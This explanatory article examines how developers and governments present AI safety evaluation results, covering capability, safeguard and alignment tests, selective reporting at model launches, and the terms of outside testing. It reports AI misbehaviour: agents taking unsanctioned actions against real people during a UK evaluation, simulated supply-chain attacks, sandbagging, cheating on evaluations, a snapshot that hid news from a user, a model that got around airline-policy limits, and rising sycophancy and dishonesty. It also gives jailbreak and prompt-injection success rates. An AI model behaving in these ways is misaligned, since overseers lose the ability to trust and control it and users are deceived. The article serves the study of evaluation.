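# Safety evaluation results as marketing and competitive signals

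## What safety evaluations are and who uses the results

A safety evaluation is a test of what harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model could do, how well its safeguards hold, or whether it behaves as its developer intended. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write software. When a user connects such a model to tools such as a browser or a command line, it can work through a long task by itself and is called an agent. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release. The British government began testing models in November 2023, and a United States government institute joined it in testing new models in 2024.

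Safety evaluations help developers decide what protections a model needs before public release. Developers and governments also publish the results, often for audiences they want to persuade, such as reporters, investors, buyers, and other governments. Whether a result is good evidence for that purpose depends on what the test measured.

### Three kinds of test

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes capability (what a system can do) from propensity (what it tends to do). A company's safeguards for a model, such as trained refusals and filters, need separate tests.

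A **capability evaluation** measures what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) defines a system as having a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Hacking is the best-documented example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested its hacking ability in two ways. The first was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The second was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first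 reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Some capability tests, called uplift studies, measure how people perform with a model's help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes one on laboratory protocols for viral recovery, a procedure for producing live virus. Non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with a group that had only the internet.

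A **safeguard evaluation** measures how often a model or product refuses or blocks harmful requests. Evaluators usually test this with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, tried a common jailbreak on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

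UK AISI measures safeguards by how much work it takes to break them. By late 2025, its testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of malicious request, for every system they tried. This took an expert 10 minutes on one leading model and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. So a model with an 8% rate under a well-known trick can still fail almost completely against a specialist with a day to work on it. AISI also cautions that an answer the model should have refused may be inaccurate or useless to a novice, so compliance is not always dangerous.

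An **alignment evaluation** tests whether a model follows instructions, stays within its authority and avoids deception. The easiest method is to ask the model what it would do, and most current safety assessments work this way. *Questionnaire Responses* argues that such answers are a poor guide to how a system behaves when it can take actions.

Testers also build situations and watch how a model behaves in them. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other parties rely on) in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A related method is the honeypot, which gives a model a chance to do harm when it appears to be unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a honeypot can expose misalignment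 but cannot provide robust evidence of alignment, since a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently outside it.

The types of safety evaluation overlap in practice. In 2026, during a routine UK AISI evaluation meant to measure cyber ability, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. UK AISI disclosed the incident and then studied it as an alignment failure.

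### What a score is

A score is a model's success rate on a particular set of tasks under a particular set-up. The set-up includes the version of the model, the tools and instructions around it (its scaffold), whether its safeguards are on, how many attempts it gets, and how much computation it may use, measured in tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes). Changing any of these can change the score. When AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In the Mythos Preview test, the network simulations had a limit of 100 million tokens. Performance was still improving at that limit, and the institute expected it to keep improving with more tokens.

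Ten attempts is also a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval around three successes runs from about 11% to 60%. A month later, UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quoted the new figures of 6 of 10 on The Last Ones and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before. The interval around 6 of 10 is roughly 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so the doubling alone is weak evidence of improvement. The Cooling Tower result makes the case for improvement a good deal stronger.

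Someone also has to decide what counts as success in an evaluation. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, explains in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that earlier methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

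A model's success on a test is stronger evidence about its abilities than a failure. If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much, which is why Barnett and Thiergart describe test results as lower bounds on ability. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold or further training, or it might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. By late 2025, UK AISI had seen models do this only when instructed to. Even a success may not carry over to real conditions. The networks in the Mythos Preview test had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether it could attack a well-defended system.

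### Which direction is good

A high score for writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, is evidence that a model is both a strong product and a dangerous one, because the skill of finding flaws is useful for repairing them and for breaking in. UK AISI calls such abilities "dual use". A low jailbreak rate is easier to advertise because only attackers want it higher. Neither score can substitute for the other, since UK AISI found minimal correlation between models' general ability and their resistance to attack in data from a public competition (an R² of 0.097, meaning that ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance).

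A low capability score can be presented as a shortcoming or as evidence of safety, depending on whose model it is. The first shortcoming listed in NIST's release on DeepSeek was that the company's models lagged behind American ones, most of all in software engineering and cyber tasks. A developer could cite the same lag in its own model as evidence that the model is safe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this argument the "inability safety case". If testers conclude that a system can't cause harm by a given route, they have a solid argument that it is safe in that respect. The strength of the argument depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability.

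Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. What matters for publicity is that a company announcing a crossed threshold reports a hazard and an advance at once. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold called High, and lists tests that might show the safeguards are adequate once a model reaches it. In one of them, testers playing the attacker train a deliberately hostile agent and check that monitoring systems catch it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored this part of the policy 50% because the tests were only "potential" and the descriptions were more high-level than precise. Barnett and Thiergart object more fundamentally that thresholds assume a warning period. Testers look for milder precursor skills, but the dangerous skill may arrive at the same time.

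### Who runs the tests and where the results appear

The developer tests the model first. It reports the results in a system card, the document released with the model, and picks some of them for the launch post, a shorter announcement for customers and the press. Picking results this way can lead to selective reporting, in which the developer publishes the results that help it and leaves out the rest.

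Testing by anyone else is called third-party evaluation. METR, a non-profit that specialises in how well models carry out long tasks unaided, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic among others. It relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them. Commercial firms also do this work. Gray Swan AI collaborated with UK AISI on the attack competition, and Scale AI built a 600-question chemistry test, DualChem, with the American government's centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale ran roughly 30 models on the test and found that they answered most of the questions they recognised as open to misuse. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) that safety claims still rely "entirely" on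 tests by companies or by vendors that companies select. That seems about right for most published claims, but "entirely" is too strong, since METR occasionally tests models after release without the developer's involvement, and governments test them too.

UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of that year. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of how safe such systems are. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* states that the institute's tests are not "government safety certificates", that it never endorses a model's safety, and that it cannot publish everything because results often include sensitive material. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the institute's view that evaluations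 cannot yet serve as certification, and adds that researchers generally consider the field an immature science, or even an "art".

CAISI belongs to NIST, the standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being President Trump's preferred term for AI. Most of its published results appeared under the name CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists its tasks, which include voluntary testing agreements with developers and assessments of both American and "adversary" systems. AP puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.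 On 24 November 2026, however, the agency asked for public comment on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, but Congress had been asking since August about the disappearance of reports on particular models.

### Four audiences and one question

The public mostly learns about these results through the press, which can draw opposite headlines from one test. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the network takeover. Tom Quinn, on the news site Digit, wrote of the same evaluation that it was too early to judge the "much-hyped" model, because UK AISI could not determine whether it threatened well-defended systems. Both articles are based on statements the institute published.

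Investors have reason to treat a capability score as a sign of future sales and a safety failure as a sign of future liability. Customers have narrower concerns, so a company that lets an agent handle its email will care about agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email, file or web page divert the agent from its user's task. In the DeepSeek evaluation, NIST reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. The US government is also a customer, and CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support NIST evaluation work during procurement.

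Governments also use results to make policy. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) attributed the Trump administration's turn away from a hands-off policy in part to Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. Governments publish their own reports to persuade, too. The UK government released the *Frontier AI Trends Report* to build trust and to "cut through hype and misinformation", according to its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025).

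A result published for promotion can still be accurate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the press release for the British report, gave improving safeguards as its first finding. Safeguards had improved, as the move from 10 minutes to 7 hours suggests. But this was the more favorable part of the evidence, since the testers had broken every system they tried and had seen much less progress outside biological misuse. A reader who took away only the improvement would have been right about that but misled about the overall state of safeguards.

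Evaluation results can also mislead when nobody is using them for publicity. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The 5% score was accurate for the original set-up but greatly understated what the model could do.

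## How developers choose and present results at a launch

Developers select a model's safety results twice before most readers see them, first for the system card and then for the launch post, where they appear alongside prices, customer testimonials and coding scores. Anyone can compare the post with the card because both are public, but few outsiders have the access needed to check the card against the tests.

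### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, within a week of new models from OpenAI and Google. Before the release, it tested several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some had no safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company's assessment of catastrophic risks used the best score that any snapshot achieved, which errs towards overstating the danger. Most of the other figures describe the finished model. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

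The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 is 153 pages long. It covers refusals, political bias, honesty, misuse of agents, agent hijacking and many behaviours that would suggest misalignment, and it ends with the biological, autonomy and cyber tests that Anthropic's safety policy requires. Anthropic had reported general capability results in launch posts rather than in its previous five cards, but this card includes them. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, begins with the claim that the model is the world's best for coding, agents and computer use. It has one short section on safety, with two claims and a chart for each.

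One claim is that Opus 4.5 is harder to trick with prompt injection (also called agent hijacking) than any other leading model. The chart reports tests by Gray Swan, the security firm behind the attack competition with UK AISI. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) transcribed the chart's values in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. They show how often attackers succeeded within a given number of attempts. All five models ran in "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering.

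| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Gray Swan both wrote and ran the test. It collected attacks from an online arena where thousands of skilled people try to break leading models, and kept a subset that had worked on several of them. These attacks are stronger than an ordinary criminal's, so the absolute rates probably overstate the everyday risk. Anthropic notes in the card that a model may resist a fixed set of known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Gray Swan also works closely with the companies whose models it ranks. A paper on a later Gray Swan competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and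 Meta, as well as from CAISI and UK AISI.

Opus 4.5's advantage over Gemini 3 Pro shrinks as attackers get more attempts. Attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 2.7 times as often as against Opus 4.5 with one attempt, but only 1.5 times as often with a hundred. A chart showing only single attempts would have made a better advertisement, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing results for one, ten and a hundred attempts. Willison still took the chart as a warning, since one attack in twenty succeeded on the first try and one in three within ten tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* made the same complaint about the success rates.

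The card includes two versions of the Gray Swan results. One covers only instructions hidden in outside data, and the other adds direct attacks and jailbreaks, which raised the attack success rates for every model. The post's chart is titled "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", which doesn't make clear which version it plots.

Opus 4.5 did far better in other set-ups. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that adapts to the model it is attacking. In a coding environment, Shade hijacked Opus 4.5 in thinking mode 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% of the time with 200. When the model was operating a computer, Shade never succeeded in 200 attempts, though the figure was 28.6% without thinking mode or extra safeguards. For its browser extension, Anthropic reported 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with its new safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have truthfully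 advertised almost any figure from 0% to 63%. It chose the test with the worst numbers, which was also the one that included Google's and OpenAI's models. The card's coding and computer-use tables compare Opus 4.5 only with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

Results are easy to misreport when they are quoted without their test conditions. VentureBeat compared the Opus 4.5 card with OpenAI's for GPT-5 and gave 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as the results for coding environments, but the card's coding table shows no result above 17.5% for Opus 4.5, even after 200 attempts.

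Anthropic also made a broader safety claim, calling Opus 4.5 its most robustly aligned model and, "we suspect, the best-aligned frontier model by any developer". The wording comes almost unchanged from the card, so Anthropic did not inflate it for the post. Most of the alignment testing compared Claude models with one another. The evidence about rivals came from Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one model plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour from a second model, and other models grade the transcript. Anthropic ran 362 of these investigations on each model, with graders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which guards against graders favouring models from their own company.

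The comparison still has weaknesses because Anthropic wrote the scenarios, used an unfinished version of Petri, and tested a snapshot of Claude from before the final release. That snapshot also speculated somewhat more often than other developers' models that it was in a test, though in under 5% of transcripts, and models may behave better than usual when they suspect a test. Anthropic's use of the word "suspect" seems about right for this kind of evidence.

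The launch post for Opus 4.5 left out less flattering results that Anthropic reported in the system card. When Anthropic replayed real conversations in which earlier Claude models had encouraged users' delusions, Opus 4.5 did worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another test, an early snapshot searched for news, received invented reports that Anthropic had shut down a research team in a scandal, and wrote the user a summary that didn't mention them. Anthropic traced this to training that teaches the model to ignore suspicious text. On biological weapons, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the next capability threshold but wrote that the evidence was "less clear" than it would like. The selection was mild, though, since Anthropic published the card and pointed readers to it.

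Anthropic used a failed test as a selling point when it launched Opus 4.5. In a customer-service benchmark, a model playing an airline agent should refuse to change a basic economy booking. Opus 4.5 upgraded the cabin, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure. In the announcement, Anthropic described the workaround as creative problem solving, and added that in other contexts, finding a clever way around intended limits could count as reward hacking, where a model games its objective.

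Developers can also leave good safety results in the system card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, begins with price, coding and knowledge work. Boris Cherny of Anthropic wrote, in a remark reposted by Willison (2026), that the model's resistance to prompt injection excited him more than any of those scores, but that the result was "a bit buried in the system card". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for the previous model, and never succeeded in 129 browser scenarios using Anthropic's own software. The 2.0% is not comparable with the 63.0% from 2025, because both the test and the number of attempts had changed.

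### Grok 4.1 and GPT-5

Elon Musk's company xAI was late to publish system cards. Fortune (2025) reported that it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing any safety tests, although it had committed to transparency about its risk assessments at a summit in Seoul the year before. xAI was publishing cards by the time it released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, and that model's card and launch post differ more sharply than Anthropic's do.

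xAI's launch post *Grok 4.1* (2025) presents the model as more likeable and more accurate. Users preferred it to its predecessor in 64.78% of blind comparisons. It came first on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers, and xAI also promoted its scores for emotional intelligence and creative writing. The company claimed a large fall in hallucinations, or invented facts, from 12.09% to 4.22% according to VentureBeat. The post's last line links to the model card.

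xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is six pages long and has two results that the post leaves out. On MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie, the dishonesty rate rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.49 for Grok 4.1 in thinking mode and 0.46 without it. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, rose from 0.07 to 0.19 and 0.23. Beside these numbers xAI wrote that training the model to be honest and less sycophantic had reduced both problems. That could be true if the company compared Grok 4.1 with and without the training, but the card has no such comparison, and next to Grok 4 the new model was worse.

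With 1,000 questions, chance alone can separate two scores of this size by about 4 points, so the 3-point rise in dishonesty without thinking could be noise, but the 6-point rise probably is not. Sycophancy more than doubled in both modes, which is the result a buyer would most want to know about. The Decoder suggested that this might be a side effect of the extra empathy. If so, the empathy xAI advertised in its post also produced the sycophancy recorded in the card.

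The choice of baseline also made the results look better. xAI reported that its new model hallucinated less than Grok 4 Fast, a quicker model, but was more dishonest and sycophantic than Grok 4. A company with several older models can usually find one that the new model outperforms.

Some errors at launches have nothing to do with which results the developer chose to present. OpenAI's livestream introducing GPT-5 in August 2025 included a chart about deception in which the bar labelled 50.0 was shorter than the one labelled 47.4 (FlowingData, 2025). According to PC Gamer, OpenAI's corrected chart put GPT-5's rate of deception in coding tasks at 16.5%, which fits the height of the original bar. The wrong label made GPT-5 look worse, so it was probably not meant to mislead. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* quotes chief executive Sam Altman's explanation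 that people were working late and were tired.

Cards contain errors as well. xAI admitted in the Grok 4.1 card that its earlier refusal results, which it had presented as multilingual, came from English prompts only. Anthropic replaced a chart in the Opus 4.5 card on the day of release because the chart showed scores from a public version of a reasoning test instead of the restricted one. Both companies disclosed the corrections themselves. An outsider could hardly have found xAI's error because the prompts are private.

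### What one good result is worth

An invented example shows how much selection can matter. Suppose a good model passes a certain safety test 90% of the time and a weak model passes it 30% of the time. A customer initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be good or weak. Among 100 good models and 100 weak ones, 90 good models and 30 weak ones would pass. After seeing one pass, the customer should therefore be 75% confident (90 out of 120) that the model is good.

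If each developer instead runs five independent tests of the same kind and publishes only the best result, a good model will almost certainly pass at least one. A weak model has a 17% chance of failing all five (0.7⁵) and an 83% chance of passing at least one. Of the same 200 models, about 100 good ones and 83 weak ones now have a pass to publish, so a pass should raise a customer's confidence that the model is good from 50% to only about 55%. A customer who doesn't know about the other tests will still be 75% confident, even though the developer has published nothing false.

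Real tests overlap, which weakens the effect. If the five tests were nearly identical, a weak model would tend to pass or fail them all, and the developer would gain much less by choosing the best result. The effect grows with the variety of tests available. Besides the test itself, a developer can vary the number of attempts, the safeguards, the thinking mode and the rival models.

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of an argument that this kind of concealment should fail. In a simple example, sellers' products range evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each seller knows its own quality and can either prove it for free or keep quiet. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 50, so any seller above 50 would do better by disclosing. Buyers would then know that the silent sellers averaged 25, so everyone above 25 would want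 to disclose too. This continues until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose. Buyers should therefore treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

The same reasoning applies to the five tests. If the customer knows that the developer could publish all five results, but the developer publishes only one pass, the customer should conclude that the model failed the other four. A weak model gets exactly one pass out of five about 36% of the time and a good model about 0.05% of the time, so the customer's confidence that the model is good should fall to roughly 0.1%. A developer with five passes could raise that confidence above 99% by publishing them all.

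That collapse depends on the customer knowing which tests exist and that the developer has run them. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed that when buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has anything to disclose, some sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers with no news. AI launches are closer to Dye's case than to the original one. A reader may know that a public benchmark exists but not whether the company ran it, and has no way of knowing about a private test.

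### Results that outsiders checked

American government testers have twice compared a Chinese developer's own figures with a broader set of tests. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), in April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. On CAISI's tests it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not drop a benchmark after seeing the result. Some of its scores show where the difference came from:

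| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating software, non-public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private set) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32%, partly estimated | 46% |

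DeepSeek had not reported results for the last three tests. Its published figures seem to have been honest, since CAISI reproduced its result on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek may have left out tests on which V4 Pro did badly. V4 Pro may also have seen questions like those in the public tests during training, which would raise its scores on those tests but not on the ones CAISI kept private. CAISI's comparison does not distinguish between these two explanations.

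CAISI also presented some results selectively. Its chart contrasting the two sets of results shows the benchmarks DeepSeek chose alongside only those from CAISI's suite on which DeepSeek lagged. CAISI discloses this in the caption and uses the whole suite for its overall score. But a reader who looked only at the chart would miss the mathematics tests on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6.

Z.ai, another Chinese company, published no benchmark results on the cyber capability, agent security or safeguards of GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. At launch, it called the model the strongest open-source one on standard coding benchmarks and placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in capability. CAISI agreed in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model was probably the best open-weight one for coding. But GLM-5.2 scored about 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI rated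 it significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

CAISI's findings in the three areas were mixed, although Grossman's and Milgrom's argument implies that they should all have been bad news. GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, which Z.ai might have wanted either to advertise or to keep quiet. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, and it resisted tailored attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, though not as long as American ones. On safeguards, it refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build working exploits when the request had no malicious framing. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

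So Z.ai passed up at least one result that would have helped it. It may never have run the test, or it may have thought its customers cared only about coding. Either way, a missing result in a launch post is weaker evidence of a bad result than the theory implies, and a buyer learns more from a test than from guessing why a result is missing.

In both reports, CAISI used American models as yardsticks and did not check their makers' launch claims. The closest check on an American developer comes from Microsoft, which sells access to Grok on its cloud service. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI wrote that the model "refuses almost all harmful requests in chat mode, even under adversarial attack". On its product page for a faster version, *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, Microsoft reports that it found Grok 4.1 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered in the same range. Grok 4.1 was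 more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on jailbreak benchmarks. Microsoft added a safety prompt that customers cannot switch off.

The two statements don't strictly conflict, because xAI reported how often Grok answered a private set of requests, while Microsoft compared Grok with other companies' models. Microsoft gives no figures, so readers can't tell how far behind Grok was. The warning still carries weight because it appears on a page meant to sell the model, although Microsoft also sells rival models.

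Promptfoo, a firm that tests AI models, found that the success rate of its attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when it could continue them over several turns of conversation. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card had no equivalent measure. Testing firms benefit from alarming results, so the exact figure needs independent replication, but the increase is consistent with Gray Swan's chart, in which every model did worse against a persistent attacker.

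### From a score to a claim of safety

Even a developer that publishes every result has to explain why the results mean that its model is safe. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs websites that track AI companies' safety practices, argued that the leading companies mostly failed to do this. He criticized reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use capability evaluations to argue that their models are not too dangerous to release.

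His main example was biology. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI called the model "on the cusp" of its High threshold but did not explain why these scores fell short of it. Google DeepMind supported its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro with six multiple-choice tests and no human comparison. Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests, usually without explaining what they meant or which of them determined its conclusion. In his view, none of the three companies made clear what result would have changed its conclusion.

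Stein-Perlman also argued that companies were testing their models too weakly. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's testers got a score of 0.21 from a version of Claude Sonnet that had scored 0.51 in tests by METR, a non-profit evaluator. Google DeepMind's result on its own research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it allowed the model several attempts. A lower score helps a company argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, and outsiders usually can't see how hard the testers tried. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman accepted that there might be a good reason for the difference but complained that Anthropic hadn't given one.

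Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5, published later that year, answers part of this criticism. A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Opus 4.5's benchmark scores were roughly high enough that Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out. The company then asked 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could do the whole job. In a trial about biological weapons, participants scored substantially higher with Opus 4.5 than with earlier models, but their plans still contained errors that would have made the plans fail. Anthropic added that it had a limited understanding of how a real weapons programme would use such help.

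Readers of that card can see how Anthropic reached its conclusions and dispute them. The conclusion about research rests heavily on the opinions of employees of Anthropic, which wants to release the model. Those opinions are weaker evidence than a score below a fixed threshold. Anthropic seemed to recognise this problem and committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to decide borderline cases.

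SpaceXAI, which started with the shortest model card, has since published longer ones. Its *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, has about 40 pages, with sections on jailbreaks, weapons, child safety and self-harm. One of Anthropic's 2026 cards adds a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for successful attacks, to its hijacking tests. Reporting more tests makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result among missing ones. It does less to address Stein-Perlman's complaint, which was about how companies reason from a score to a verdict.

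That reasoning also assumes that a test measures what its name suggests. Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues examined this assumption in a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, with 29 expert reviewers. They found frequent weaknesses in the definitions of what was being measured, the choice of tasks and the scoring. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The researchers cited "safety" and "robustness" among the qualities too abstract to measure without a careful definition.

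Launch claims use broad terms for narrow measurements. "Best-aligned" in Anthropic's post refers to scores that other models gave to conversations in invented scenarios, and "dishonesty" in the Grok 4.1 card refers to contradictions on a fixed list of questions. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 reports results from the MASK-Rectified test instead of the original MASK, so its dishonesty figures may not be comparable with the ones that rose in 2025.

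## How outside testing is arranged and cited

Developers often answer doubts about their own tests by citing outside tests. Unless a model is already on sale, an outsider can test it only if the developer agrees. The two then agree on what the tester will see, for how long, which version of the model it will get, and who reads the report before publication. Developers that cite the result rarely mention these terms, although they affect how much the result proves.

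### Access, versions and the right to publish

METR, a non-profit evaluator, depends on AI companies for access but not for income, and the terms of that access have varied by project. In 2026 it spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has much narrower terms. It is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

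| Project | What the tester saw | The developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on risks at four companies, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning, and non-public evidence | Companies approved which non-public evidence appeared, with no editorial control |
| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI reviewed and approved the post |
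| METR on Anthropic's pace of progress, November 2026 | Training and computing data, results from unreleased models, and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| SecureBio on Anthropic, October 2026 | The risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve publication |

METR (2026) explains the terms of its GPT-5.6 Sol test in unusual detail. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It included a similar note in its report on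 an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

A company's right to block publication can shape what the public learns even if the company never uses it, because a tester that wants another invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. Readers also cannot tell how many reports were never published. METR considers some review reasonable, since a company will share more technical detail if it can keep that detail from rivals. However, the same detail may be the evidence for a risk.

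OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators in September 2026. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that the two companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters also saw a contract that could stop a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own conclusions. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full texts and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

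Outside test results also depend on which version of the model was tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, advised Anthropic against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived so often. Customers never used that snapshot, and Anthropic, which published the advice in its system card, said that later training had largely fixed the problem.

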